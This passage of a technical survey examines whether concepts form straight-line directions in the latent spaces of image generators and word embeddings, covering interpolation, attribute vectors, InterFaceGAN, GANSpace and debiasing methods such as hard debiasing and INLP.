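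This comparison is more informative than examples of good interpolations alone, because the ordinary autoencoder also had a recurrent decoder. The prior therefore seems to have filled the gaps between codes. But the decoder also accounts for some of the grammar, since it is itself a recurrent language model. In most early training runs, it didn't use the latent vector at all. Bowman and colleagues prevented this by introducing the penalty gradually and hiding some of the previous words from the decoder during training. Even then, the latent vectors encoded mostly sentence length and parts of speech, and "the pain was unbearable" could lie near "the thought made me smile".

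### Why the straight line is a doubtful path

White pointed out that in a space with many dimensions, the midpoint of a straight line between two random vectors is unusually close to the origin. The squared length of a standard normal vector is the sum of its squared entries, each of which averages 1, so in 100 dimensions the length is close to √100 = 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging two independent vectors halves the variance of each entry, so the midpoint has a length of about √50, or 7.1. This is about four standard deviations below the typical length, and only about seven in a million random draws are that short.

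The prior's density is still highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that almost all draws fall in a thin shell at a distance of about 10. During training, the decoder rarely receives points from the region the shell encloses, so nothing guarantees that it will produce a good picture there. In two dimensions, as in Kingma and Welling's grid, the problem hardly arises, because many draws fall near the center.

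White proposed spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead:

slerp(z₀, z₁; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₀ + sin(tθ) z₁] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For z₀ = (10, 0) and z₁ = (0, 10), the midpoint of the straight line is (5, 5), with length 7.1, while the midpoint of the arc is (7.1, 7.1), with length 10. In White's examples from a DCGAN with a uniform prior, the straight path gave weak pictures near the middle and the arc did not. White judged these by eye too.

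Spherical interpolation does not fit well with the idea of a linear readout. Suppose a weighted sum of the latent coordinates measures how much a face smiles, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length both score 1. The midpoint of the straight line between them also scores 1, but the midpoint of the arc scores 1.41, so the face halfway along the arc should smile more broadly than either original. If the arc still gives the more natural blend, the generator probably responds mainly to the direction of the latent vector and much less to its length.

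Another remedy is to change the prior so that points between two samples are no longer unusual. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) compares straight paths under a normal prior and a gamma-based prior, using DCGAN-style generators on images of bedrooms, kitchens, digits and other subjects. Straight lines work in this approach because the designer has chosen a prior that suits them.

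### Shortest paths

A different response is to let the decoder determine the path. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, measures a path by how much the decoded picture changes along it. If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z, a tiny step Δ changes the picture by JΔ, and the squared size of that change is

Δᵀ(JᵀJ)Δ

Adding up the sizes of these changes gives the length of the path. The shortest path between two latent vectors, called a geodesic, usually curves, as the shortest flight between two cities does on a flat map. These lengths depend only on the pictures, so they stay the same if we relabel the points of the latent space.

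A geodesic can still take the wrong route where there are no data. Hauberg placed data on a circle in a two-dimensional latent space and fitted several functions from that space to 1,000 dimensions. The correct shortest paths follow the circle. One standard method gave a nearly constant output away from the data, so crossing the empty region added almost no length and the paths left the circle. Another method produced almost straight paths. The paths followed the circle only when their length also accounted for the model's uncertainty in regions without data.

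*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) tests how stable these measurements are by training 30 models from different random starting points and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of examples in each. Geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances. The images along the two kinds of path looked very similar, so good-looking images along a straight path are weak evidence that the latent space is flat.

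### Perceptual path length

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) measured the quality of interpolation numerically instead of judging it by eye. Their generator, StyleGAN, has two latent spaces, Z and W. An eight-layer mapping network turns the usual random vector z in Z into a vector w of the same size in W, and the rest of the generator makes the picture from w.

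They added the second space, W, because a fixed prior can warp the first, Z. Suppose the training photographs contain no men with long hair. The generator must turn every point sampled from Z into a face like those in the photographs, so no region of Z can represent long-haired men, and the generator has to warp the other combinations to fill the space. W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping.

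Perceptual path length measures how fast the picture changes along an interpolation. For W it is the average of

(1/ε²) d(g(w(t)), g(w(t + ε)))

where g makes the picture, w(t) is a random point on a straight line between two random vectors, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d comes from a network for recognizing images, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. It grows with the square of a small change, which is why the formula divides by ε². In Z, Karras and colleagues used spherical interpolation. They averaged over 100,000 samples.

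The measure penalizes sudden changes and detours. For example, if the last picture on a path differs from the first by one unit and the change happens at a constant speed, the average squared speed is 1. If the picture stays the same for three quarters of the path and then changes four times as fast, the average is 4² × ¼ = 4. If it changes by two units and then back by one at a constant speed, it covers three units and the average is 3² = 9. However, a generator that makes every picture alike would score 0, so a low value is meaningful only if the pictures are also varied.

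Karras and colleagues also measured how well a flat boundary in the latent space separates pictures with and without each of 40 attributes, such as male and female faces. A score of 1 would be perfect. For generators trained on the same face photographs, the results were:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
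| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| Style-based with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 3.54 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator improved its pictures but made Z far more entangled. So a GAN can produce better pictures from a more entangled latent space, as long as a later layer disentangles it.

The last two rows show that a smooth interpolation is a poor guide to how linearly separable a concept is. The noise inputs supply random details, such as the placement of single hairs, that the latent vector would otherwise have to produce. They cut the path length by more than half but barely changed the separability. Without them, the style-based generator had a longer path than the traditional one, but its attributes were much easier to separate.

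W also has gaps, regions the mapping network never produces, and a straight line between two points of W can cross them. Karras and colleagues therefore expected path length to be lower near the endpoints, and in the traditional generator with a mapping network it was 212.2 there, compared with 324.5 over whole paths. They also found that path length rose slowly late in training while the pictures were still improving, so training for realistic pictures does not by itself keep straightening the space.

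*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) trains a later version of StyleGAN directly for smooth paths by adding a path-length penalty to the training objective. The penalty also made it much easier to find the latent vector behind a given picture. Smooth paths in that model therefore result partly from its design, as word2vec's analogies do.

### Smooth blends without a concept direction

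Ordinary network layers are continuous functions, so a small enough step in the latent space always makes a small change in the picture. A successful interpolation also shows that the picture changes gradually even over fairly large steps, and that the points in between decode to realistic examples. This is good evidence that the latent space has few gaps along the paths tested, and that the model has done more than store its training examples.

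Encoding a concept as a direction requires either a constant offset or a linear readout. Interpolation doesn't test for either, because it connects a single pair of examples that usually differ in many ways.

For example, suppose the angle of a two-dimensional latent vector determines the color of a ball, as on a color wheel. Every latent vector except the origin gives a valid picture, and the color changes smoothly along any line that avoids the origin. But adding the same vector changes the color differently depending on the starting point, and the position on the wheel is not a weighted sum of the coordinates. The same is true of the months, which word embeddings place on a circle.

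The prior that makes interpolation work may also make concepts harder to read out linearly. When Bowman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their sentence vectors, they warned that the normal distribution of a VAE's codes probably discourages linear separability. A prior with a single central cluster pushes the encoder to pack examples together, and a wide gap between two classes would leave probable regions of the space empty.

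### The same pictures with bent lines

A more general argument shows that matching the data and the prior cannot make concepts straight. Hauberg takes a trained VAE and rotates every latent vector about the origin, by an angle that depends on its length:

θ(z) = sin(π‖z‖)

The swirl rotates each circle around the origin as a whole, but rotates different circles by different amounts. The density of a standard normal distribution depends only on distance from the origin, so the swirl leaves the distribution unchanged. If we replace the decoder f with one that first undoes the swirl and then applies f, the new model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities.

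Take three pictures that lie on a straight line in the original space. With angles in radians, the swirl moves them as follows:

| Original vector | Length | Rotation | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.27, 0.42) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | −1 | (0.81, −1.26) |

The middle picture is no longer on the line between the other two. The midpoint of the first and third new vectors is (0.54, −0.42), and undoing the swirl takes it to about (0.05, −0.68), far from (1, 0). Interpolating between the same two pictures in the new model therefore gives a different picture halfway. An offset that was constant in the original space will generally vary across the new one, and a linear readout will generally become non-linear.

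Hauberg concludes that when vector arithmetic works in such a space, it is either luck or due to unspecified aspects of the model. One such aspect could be the decoder's complexity, since a decoder that has to undo a swirl is more complicated and training may be less likely to find it. The encoder matters too, because it usually produces normal distributions with a separate variance for each dimension, and the swirl would distort their shape. If straight lines are meaningful, the reason must be biases like these, which come from the architecture and the training method.

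### The disentanglement theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about disentanglement, the aim of giving each factor of variation its own latent coordinate. If there are at least two latent coordinates and they are independent, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. Without labels or other assumptions, no method can tell from the pictures which set of coordinates is the right one.

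The proof builds such a map in stages:

1. Convert each coordinate into a uniform variable, using its cumulative distribution.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which rotates or reflects the space and preserves the normal distribution.
4. Reverse the first two stages.

If the prior is already standard normal, the conversions cancel and only the matrix remains. In two dimensions, one possible map is

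(z₁, z₂) → (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, −0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂)

If z₁ controlled glasses and z₂ controlled smiling, each new coordinate affects both. But straight lines stay straight, and both concepts still have constant directions, (0.8, −0.6) for glasses and (−0.6, −0.8) for smiling. For a normal prior, this construction therefore undermines the claim that each coordinate is a concept, but not the claim that concepts are directions, which Hauberg's swirl challenges. With a uniform prior like DCGAN's, the conversions do not cancel, and the construction also bends straight lines.

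Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. They stress that the theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, so suitable assumptions about the model and the data can still make the problem solvable.

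*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) shows that assumptions built into an ordinary VAE's encoder can break the symmetry of the normal prior. If the encoder's variances differ across all the latent dimensions, the only orthogonal maps that keep its distributions in the permitted form are those that reorder the coordinates. The 2026 paper *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* instead restricts the function from latent variables to data and requires that at most one latent variable be normally distributed, a condition that the standard VAE prior violates.

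The result most relevant to directions comes from *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022). It covers decoders made of flat pieces, such as networks with the common ReLU activation. If such a decoder is continuous and maps different latent vectors to different outputs, and the prior is standard normal, then the distribution of the data determines the latent space up to an orthogonal map. This rules out the swirl, because a decoder that undid it exactly would have curved pieces.

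The theorem assumes a perfect fit, and a large ReLU network could still closely approximate a swirl. In practice, though, the latent spaces are fairly reproducible. Kivva and colleagues trained a VAE with a clustered prior ten times on handwritten digits, and the average correlation between the learned spaces was 0.70 on a strong version of their measure and 0.91 on a weak one. But training runs can agree on which lines are straight without any of those lines representing a concept. For example, ten runs could all arrange colors in the same wheel.

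## Attribute directions in the latent spaces of image generators

An attribute direction has to pass a harder test than a smooth blend, which involves only two images. Researchers estimate a vector from some images, add it to the latent vectors of others, and check whether the same change appears each time. If a vector computed from smiling and unsmiling women also adds a smile to an image of a man, the step for "smiling" is roughly the same in both parts of the latent space. This tests both whether the offset is constant and whether the generator turns the shifted vector into the right image.

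Latent-vector arithmetic in an image generator is in one respect a stricter test than a word analogy. The offset method for words relies on a nearest-neighbor search that excludes the input words, whereas a generator decodes any latent vector into a picture, so no search can correct an inaccurate result. But the scoring was looser in early work, because researchers judged the pictures by eye. In *Latent Space Cartography*, Liu, Jun and colleagues (2019) surveyed 54 papers on the latent spaces of generative models and found that 18 showed interpolations but only three tried this kind of arithmetic.

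### Arithmetic on generated faces

The first well-known examples came from DCGAN, which Radford and colleagues also trained on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images. A GAN has no encoder, so they worked with faces that the generator had made:

1. Pick three generated faces for each of three descriptions: smiling woman, neutral woman and neutral man.
2. Average the three latent vectors in each group.
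3. Compute y = smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man from the averages.
4. Feed y to the generator.

The result was a smiling man. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces, because the faces did not line up.

With only one face per description, the results were unstable. Averaging the latent vectors of three faces probably helps in two ways. It cancels some of what is peculiar to each face, such as the hair or the background, as averaging offsets does for words. It also keeps y at a normal length. If the latent vectors are independent apart from the concepts they share, adding and subtracting three single vectors triples the variance of each entry. That makes y about 1.7 times as long as a typical latent vector, and vectors that long were rare in the generator's training. The mean of three vectors has a third of the variance, so adding and subtracting three means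 gives y the usual length.

The smiling man is a fairly weak test of a constant offset, because y starts from the average of three particular men. In a stronger test, Radford and colleagues averaged the latent vectors of four faces looking left and four looking right, and took the difference as a "turn" vector. Adding multiples of this vector to the latent vectors of random faces reliably turned the faces.

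*GANspection* (2019) repeated the smiling-man arithmetic on a later GAN, and also moved brown, curly hair from a man to a woman.

The arithmetic does not depend on adversarial training either. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* introduced a method called GLO, which has neither a discriminator nor an encoder. It gives every training picture x_i its own latent vector z_i and adjusts the vectors and the generator g together to minimize the average reconstruction error:

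(1/N) Σ_i ℓ(g(z_i), x_i)

After each update, GLO scales any latent vector longer than 1 back to length 1. Taking the average latent vector for three images of men with sunglasses, subtracting the average for three men without and adding the average for three women without produced an image of a woman with sunglasses. GLO has no adversarial training, but its generator has the same convolutional design as DCGAN's, so the design may explain more of the structure than adversarial training does. However, GLO's latent vectors were initialized with principal component analysis, a linear method, and some of their linear structure may come from it.

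### Attribute vectors from labeled photographs

A model with an encoder can use real photographs, and so can average over thousands of examples. The attribute vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean of z over images with the attribute) − (mean of z over images without it)

Editing a picture involves encoding it as z, adding a multiple α of the attribute direction v to get z + αv, and decoding the result. A positive α adds the attribute and a negative α removes it.

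*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) applied this formula to a hybrid in which one network serves as both a VAE's decoder and a GAN's generator. The researchers trained the model on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. They left the labels out of training and used them only afterwards, to compute the means. When they added the vector for bangs, the new hair matched the color and texture of each person's own hair. The same vector therefore produced different pixels on different faces, as expected if it represents the concept of bangs rather than a fixed image of them.

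A few thousand labeled faces are enough to compute an attribute vector. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) computed an eyeglasses vector from 1,000 faces with eyeglasses and 1,000 without, and a smile vector in the same way. Adding the smile vector to the latent code of an unsmiling man, with its weight α rising from 0 to 1, gradually made him smile. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) got similar transitions using 2,000 faces with each attribute and 2,000 without. In *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018), subtracting a smile vector made the faces frown, although the vector came only from faces labeled "smile" and "no smile".

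An attribute vector can also serve as a readout. White took the dot product of each encoded face with the attribute vector and used a cut-off to decide whether the attribute was present. Over the 40 CelebA attributes, this was right 86 percent of the time for a VAE and 84 percent for a GAN with an encoder. These averages are flattering, because always answering "no" scores well on rare attributes such as baldness. For three attributes whose frequencies White gives, the comparison is more informative:

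| Attribute | Best constant answer (%) | VAE (%) | GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 52 | 87 | 68 |
| Mouth open | 52 | 78 | 67 |
| Male | 58 | 81 | 80 |

The GAN's smile vector adds and removes smiles convincingly in White's pictures even though it is a mediocre detector of them, so a vector's success at editing doesn't show that it is good at detection.

### How a correlated attribute contaminates the vector

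The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. White discovered this after building an online service that added and removed smiles. When it removed a smile, it also made the face more masculine.

The reason is that women in CelebA smile more often than men:

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

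Assume that latent vectors are perfectly additive, so that a smile adds a vector S and being male adds a vector M. Men make up 17/48 of the smiling faces, or 35 percent, and 25/52 of the others, or 48 percent. The difference of means is therefore

v = S + (0.35 − 0.48) M = S − 0.13 M

Adding v moves a face 13 percent of the way from male to female, and subtracting it moves the face equally far in the other direction.

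White corrected for this by repeating images until the groups were balanced. For example, if we count each smiling man 31/17 times and each unsmiling man 27/25 times, men make up half of both groups. The coefficient of M is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so v equals S. The change of gender disappeared from White's pictures after balancing.

Smiling and having an open mouth are much more strongly correlated. In CelebA, 75 percent of smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23 percent of other faces, so an uncorrected smile vector includes about half of the vector for opening the mouth. After balancing the data, White had separate vectors for smiling and opening the mouth, and could widen a smile while keeping the mouth closed.

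Balancing requires a label for the correlated attribute, which is not always available. VAE pictures tend to be blurry, and White tried to sharpen them by subtracting a vector for CelebA's "blurry" label. This also brightened them, apparently because the people who labeled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so White blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions, and took the difference between their mean encodings. Each pair differed only in blur, and the new vector sharpened pictures without brightening them.

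In the example with S and M, every concept has a constant direction, and the contamination comes entirely from the sample. This means that an edit can change other attributes without that being, by itself, evidence against linear structure. A convincing edit is also not evidence that the vector represents only the concept it is named after.

### Separating planes and projection

*InterFaceGAN* (2020) replaced the difference of means with a linear classifier and measured the results on a large scale. The method has five steps:

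1. Draw 500,000 random latent vectors and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a network trained on labeled photographs.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70 percent of these to find a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between the two groups of latent vectors.
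5. Take the vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary, and edit a face by replacing z with z + αn.

In a GAN called PGGAN, the boundaries correctly classified more than 95 percent of the held-out extreme faces. These are easy cases, because step 3 discards in-between faces, such as middle-aged ones. The boundaries also correctly classified more than 75 percent of the 480,000 faces that step 3 had left out. This figure is closer to what a linear readout achieves on ordinary faces, although some of the errors may be mistakes by the scoring network.

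Editing also worked on faces that were rare in the training data. Moving along the pose direction turned heads to a full profile, and moving along the eyeglasses direction put glasses on many faces. The researchers then labeled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a direction for picture quality, which they used to repair some of the generator's mistakes.

However, attributes were often entangled. Making a face older, for example, also made it more masculine. If each attribute's score is proportional to n · z, and z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the correlation between two scores is exactly n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between their directions. A GAN that reproduces a positive correlation in its training photographs, such as that between age and eyeglasses, must therefore place the two directions at less than a right angle, so increasing one attribute also increases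 the other. *InterFaceGAN* found that the correlations in the photographs, the correlations in the generated faces and the cosines between the directions were similar.

To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, the method subtracts the part of n₁ that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Suppose that the eyeglasses direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the age direction n₂ is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so the corrected eyeglasses direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). Moving along it doesn't change n₂ · z, so the predicted age stays the same. In PGGAN, moving along a corrected eyeglasses direction added glasses without making people older, and moving along a corrected age direction made people older without making them more masculine. In a harder case, where the gender direction was corrected for both eyeglasses and age, part of one person's hair merged with the background.

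Edits also failed over long distances. The person stayed recognizable near the boundary, but far from it the generator produced someone else. This is only weak evidence against the direction, because the generator was trained on almost no vectors from that region. In a 512-dimensional space with a standard normal prior, fewer than one random vector in a million lies more than five units from a given boundary through the origin.

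### StyleGAN's learned intermediate space

In Z, the space of random vectors, the correlation between two linear scores determines the angle between their directions. StyleGAN's learned space W has no fixed distribution, so correlated attributes can have perpendicular directions there. Karras and colleagues expected training to separate the factors in W, because realistic images should be easier to generate from well-separated factors.

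To compute their separability score, they generated 200,000 faces, labeled them with a classifier for each of CelebA's 40 attributes, and dropped the half about which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear SVM to the latent vectors of the rest. If Y_i is the classifier's label for attribute i and X_i is the SVM's prediction, the score is

exp(Σ_i H(Y_i | X_i))

where H(Y_i | X_i) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known.

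A deeper mapping network between Z and W improved the score, from 9.88 without a mapping network to 6.81 with one layer, 6.25 with two and 3.79 with eight. The exponential exaggerates these differences. A score of 9.88 means an average uncertainty of 0.057 per attribute and 3.79 means 0.033, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Rare attributes also add little to the sum, even when the SVM gives no information about them, because there is little uncertainty about them to begin with. W is more linear than Z by this measure, but the score does not imply that all 40 attributes have good directions.

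The average of all vectors in W decodes to an average-looking face. Moving any face's vector through this average and out the other side produces what Karras and colleagues call an anti-face, in which viewpoint, glasses, age, coloring, hair length and often gender flip to their opposites. We would expect this if many attributes correspond to directions with a positive and a negative end.

*InterFaceGAN* tested both spaces on edits. A face-recognition network compared each face before and after an edit and gave the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means less resemblance to the original person:

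| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Edits in W preserved identity best, except when changing pose, and the advantage was clearest over long distances. Moving far along the pose direction in Z also changed a person's skin color, while edits in W were more robust.

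Nearly all the attribute boundaries in W were perpendicular, yet edits that made people look older still tended to add glasses. Projection could not fix this, because perpendicular directions have no shared component to subtract. In Z, projection produced an edit that aged people without adding glasses. Perpendicular directions therefore guarantee independent edits only when the latent vectors have a suitable distribution and the attributes are linear in that space.

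StyleGAN's vector w enters the generator separately at each layer, and a direction can have different effects at different layers. When *InterFaceGAN* applied the gender direction only at the third and fourth of 18 layers, the gender score rose by 0.44, compared with 0.45 when it applied the direction at all 18. Pose depended mostly on the first two layers. Changing the last ten layers, which control texture and color, had little effect on any of the five attributes. For StyleGAN, the best description of a concept is therefore often a direction and a range of layers.

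### Directions found without labels

A classifier finds the best boundary for whatever attribute the researcher has chosen, so its success does not show that the attribute is important to the generator. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) looked for directions first and named them afterwards. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. For StyleGAN, they drew random vectors z, computed the corresponding vectors w, and found the principal components of the w vectors. A user then moves a slider for each component to see what changes in the image.

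Principal component analysis would be pointless in Z, because the prior varies equally in every direction. Another GAN, BigGAN, has no W, so Härkönen and colleagues took the components from the activations of an early layer instead. For each component, they used linear regression to find the direction in Z that best matched it.

In every model examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to about the first 20 components. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, fixing the first eight of the 512 coordinates and randomizing the rest changed the cat and the background but kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same. Randomizing only the first eight changed the pose but not the cat's appearance. Eight randomly chosen directions had no such distinctive effect. The generator's most variable directions therefore have some visual meaning, even though nobody supplied labels.

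Principal components do not always correspond to single concepts. In a model of faces, the first component controlled gender fairly cleanly, but the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. Principal components have to be perpendicular and follow the variance of the data, but concepts don't have to do either. Härkönen and colleagues also chose and named the useful edits by eye.

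Some of the entanglement reflected the training photographs. Making a car look sportier also placed it on an open road, while making it look more like a family car moved it to woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

Other edits worked on only some of the pictures. The direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and the one for lipstick did little to male faces. This is a different problem from contamination. The same vector has different effects at different starting points, so the attribute does not simply add to the others. The training images presumably included few wrinkled children, so training did little to make the generator represent them.

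### A vocabulary of directions tested on people

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, ran a controlled test instead of relying on researchers' visual judgment. They used a BigGAN trained on scenes to generate pictures of cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). They began with 1,280 directions, each chosen to leave one layer of the generator nearly unchanged so that it would alter only part of the picture. Crowd workers saw pictures before and after each move and described the difference in their own words.

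Most descriptions mentioned several things at once. Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the directions add up, for example that

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

and used a regression to find the set of single-word directions that best reproduced all the original ones. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because "red" means one color for hair and another for brick. Their vocabulary contained 1,372 concepts that appeared more than once, including "snow" and "festive".

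In the test, new participants saw a starting picture and four altered versions. One version was made with the direction for a given word and the other three with different directions, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Test | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| New latent vectors, same kind of scene | 66 |
| A different kind of scene | 39 |
| Two concepts combined | 44 |

The first result is good evidence that many of the directions work on pictures other than the ones that produced them. Participants recognized 94 percent of the concepts more often than chance. Among the most frequent concepts, they did better on attributes such as colors and lighting (79 percent) than on objects (64 percent) or geometry, such as camera angle and size (47 percent).

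The second result suggests that the directions depend heavily on context. Some did transfer, such as the snow direction, which put snow in a medina although the training pictures of medinas contained none. But participants were wrong more often than right, even though many of the concepts make sense in more than one kind of scene. One vector may not be enough to brighten both a kitchen and a cottage, because the kitchen might need more lamps and the cottage stronger sunlight.

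For the third test, Schwettmann and colleagues averaged two directions, such as "mountain" and "dark", and asked participants which picture contained both concepts. This was harder because two of the wrong answers each contained one of the concepts, and participants who answered wrongly tended to choose one of these. The directions therefore combine by addition to some extent. This experiment tests additive composition more directly than a single edit can.

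### When a direction is too simple

A direction that seems to represent a concept can instead represent a simple pixel pattern. Liu and colleagues built a tool for inspecting latent spaces and tried it on VAEs trained on 24,000 emoji images. One user computed a vector from male faces to female ones. It gave longer hair to a health worker and to a man in a turban, without changing the turban. But it barely changed the plain "man" emoji and failed on a full-body picture of a man dancing. The user concluded that the vector only added dark pixels at certain places in the image, rather than representing gender or hair. Testing it only on typical faces would not have revealed this.

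The number of latent dimensions also affects how well an attribute vector works. Another user computed a vector that added a black outline to smileys and applied it to a picture of a cookie. With 32 latent dimensions, the cookie gained an outline. With 16 it also changed color, with eight the model confused the outline with the surrounding shadows, and with four the result was a rectangle. Yet in all four spaces the vector worked reasonably well on the average smiley. A small space may represent an attribute consistently among similar pictures but have too few dimensions to separate it from other features.

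To check for such problems, the tool computes the cosines between the offsets of the individual pairs that make up an attribute vector and compares them with the cosines for random pairs. This comparison is useful because averaging the offsets produces a vector whether or not the pairs agree.

### Diffusion and flow models

Most newer image generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The starting noise has as many entries as the picture or a compressed version of it, and these models have no compact layer of concepts like W. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the activations of the network that performs the steps.

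Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, added a vector to the activations in the narrowest layer of a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a small set of activations and then expands it again. They did this at each denoising step, but used the altered activations only to predict the finished picture. They left the other part of the step unchanged because changing both made the effects nearly cancel. A small additional network learned to produce the vectors from a text description, such as "smiling".

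The vectors behaved much like attribute vectors in a GAN. A change computed for one image had a similar effect on others, as did the average of the changes computed for several images. Larger multiples of a vector gave stronger effects, negative multiples reversed them, and adding two vectors combined their edits. Editing with a constant offset therefore does not require a low-dimensional latent vector or adversarial training. But Kwon and colleagues trained their vectors to produce the edits, so the results show that suitable directions exist but not that the model uses them when it generates an image without edits.

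Many flow models use transformers, which have no such narrow layer. *FluxSpace* (2025) edits pictures from one of them, Flux, through the outputs of its attention layers. It computes the output for a prompt that describes the edit, such as "eyeglasses", removes the part that points the same way as the output without the edit, and adds a multiple of what remains. The subtraction is the same kind of projection that *InterFaceGAN* uses, but the method recomputes the vector for each picture and step. Good edits are evidence that moving in a straight line works near a given picture, but they do not require one direction that works for every picture.

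## How these results led to linear interpretability methods

In their 2013 paper on negative sampling, Mikolov and colleagues suggested that even non-linear models tend to learn a linear structure for words. They pointed out that word vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, perform much better on analogies as the training text grows. This addressed the objection that word2vec's success on analogies could be peculiar to that model, since its designers built it to suit addition and subtraction.

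The evidence for this suggestion was weak. The recurrent network scored lowest of the four architectures compared that year, and a model can score well on analogies without having parallel offsets. The network also adds the current word's embedding to a term for the earlier words before applying its non-linear function to the sum, so the embeddings enter the computation at a linear step even though the network as a whole is non-linear.

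### Removing gender from word embeddings

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes one of the first attempts to edit a concept using its direction. If a unit vector g points along gender, then w · g measures how gendered a word vector w is, and subtracting (w · g)g from w should remove the gender.

Bolukbasi et al. (2016) began with ten pairs of gendered words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and found that the offsets were not parallel. They attributed this to the different associations of each pair, the second meanings of some words (as in "to grandfather a regulation"), and noise in word counts. They therefore took the gender direction g to be the first principal component of the ten offsets, which accounted for most of their variance. Occupations' scores along she − he had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings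 of how stereotyped each occupation is.

For every word that ought to be neutral, they replaced the vector w with

(w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along the gender direction g, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6 percent after it. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57 percent, so the change did little damage elsewhere.

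Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias remained after the edit. They used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors of the 500 words that were originally most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased into two clusters, without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

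An invented example shows how this can happen. Let g be (1, 0, 0), nurse (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) and captain (−0.48, −0.6, 0.64). The edit turns nurse into (0, 0.68, 0.73) and captain into (0, −0.68, 0.73). Neither edited vector has a component along g, but the second coordinate still separates them.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. Their finding is strong evidence that one direction does not hold everything an embedding encodes about gender. It is weaker evidence against additive composition, because the second coordinate in the example could be a separate feature, such as caring work, that correlates with gender in the training text.

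Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, looked for the remaining directions automatically:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict whether a word is male-biased or female-biased.
2. Replace every vector h with h − (w · h)w / ‖w‖², which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

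They tried this on GloVe vectors, and also removed ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs for comparison:

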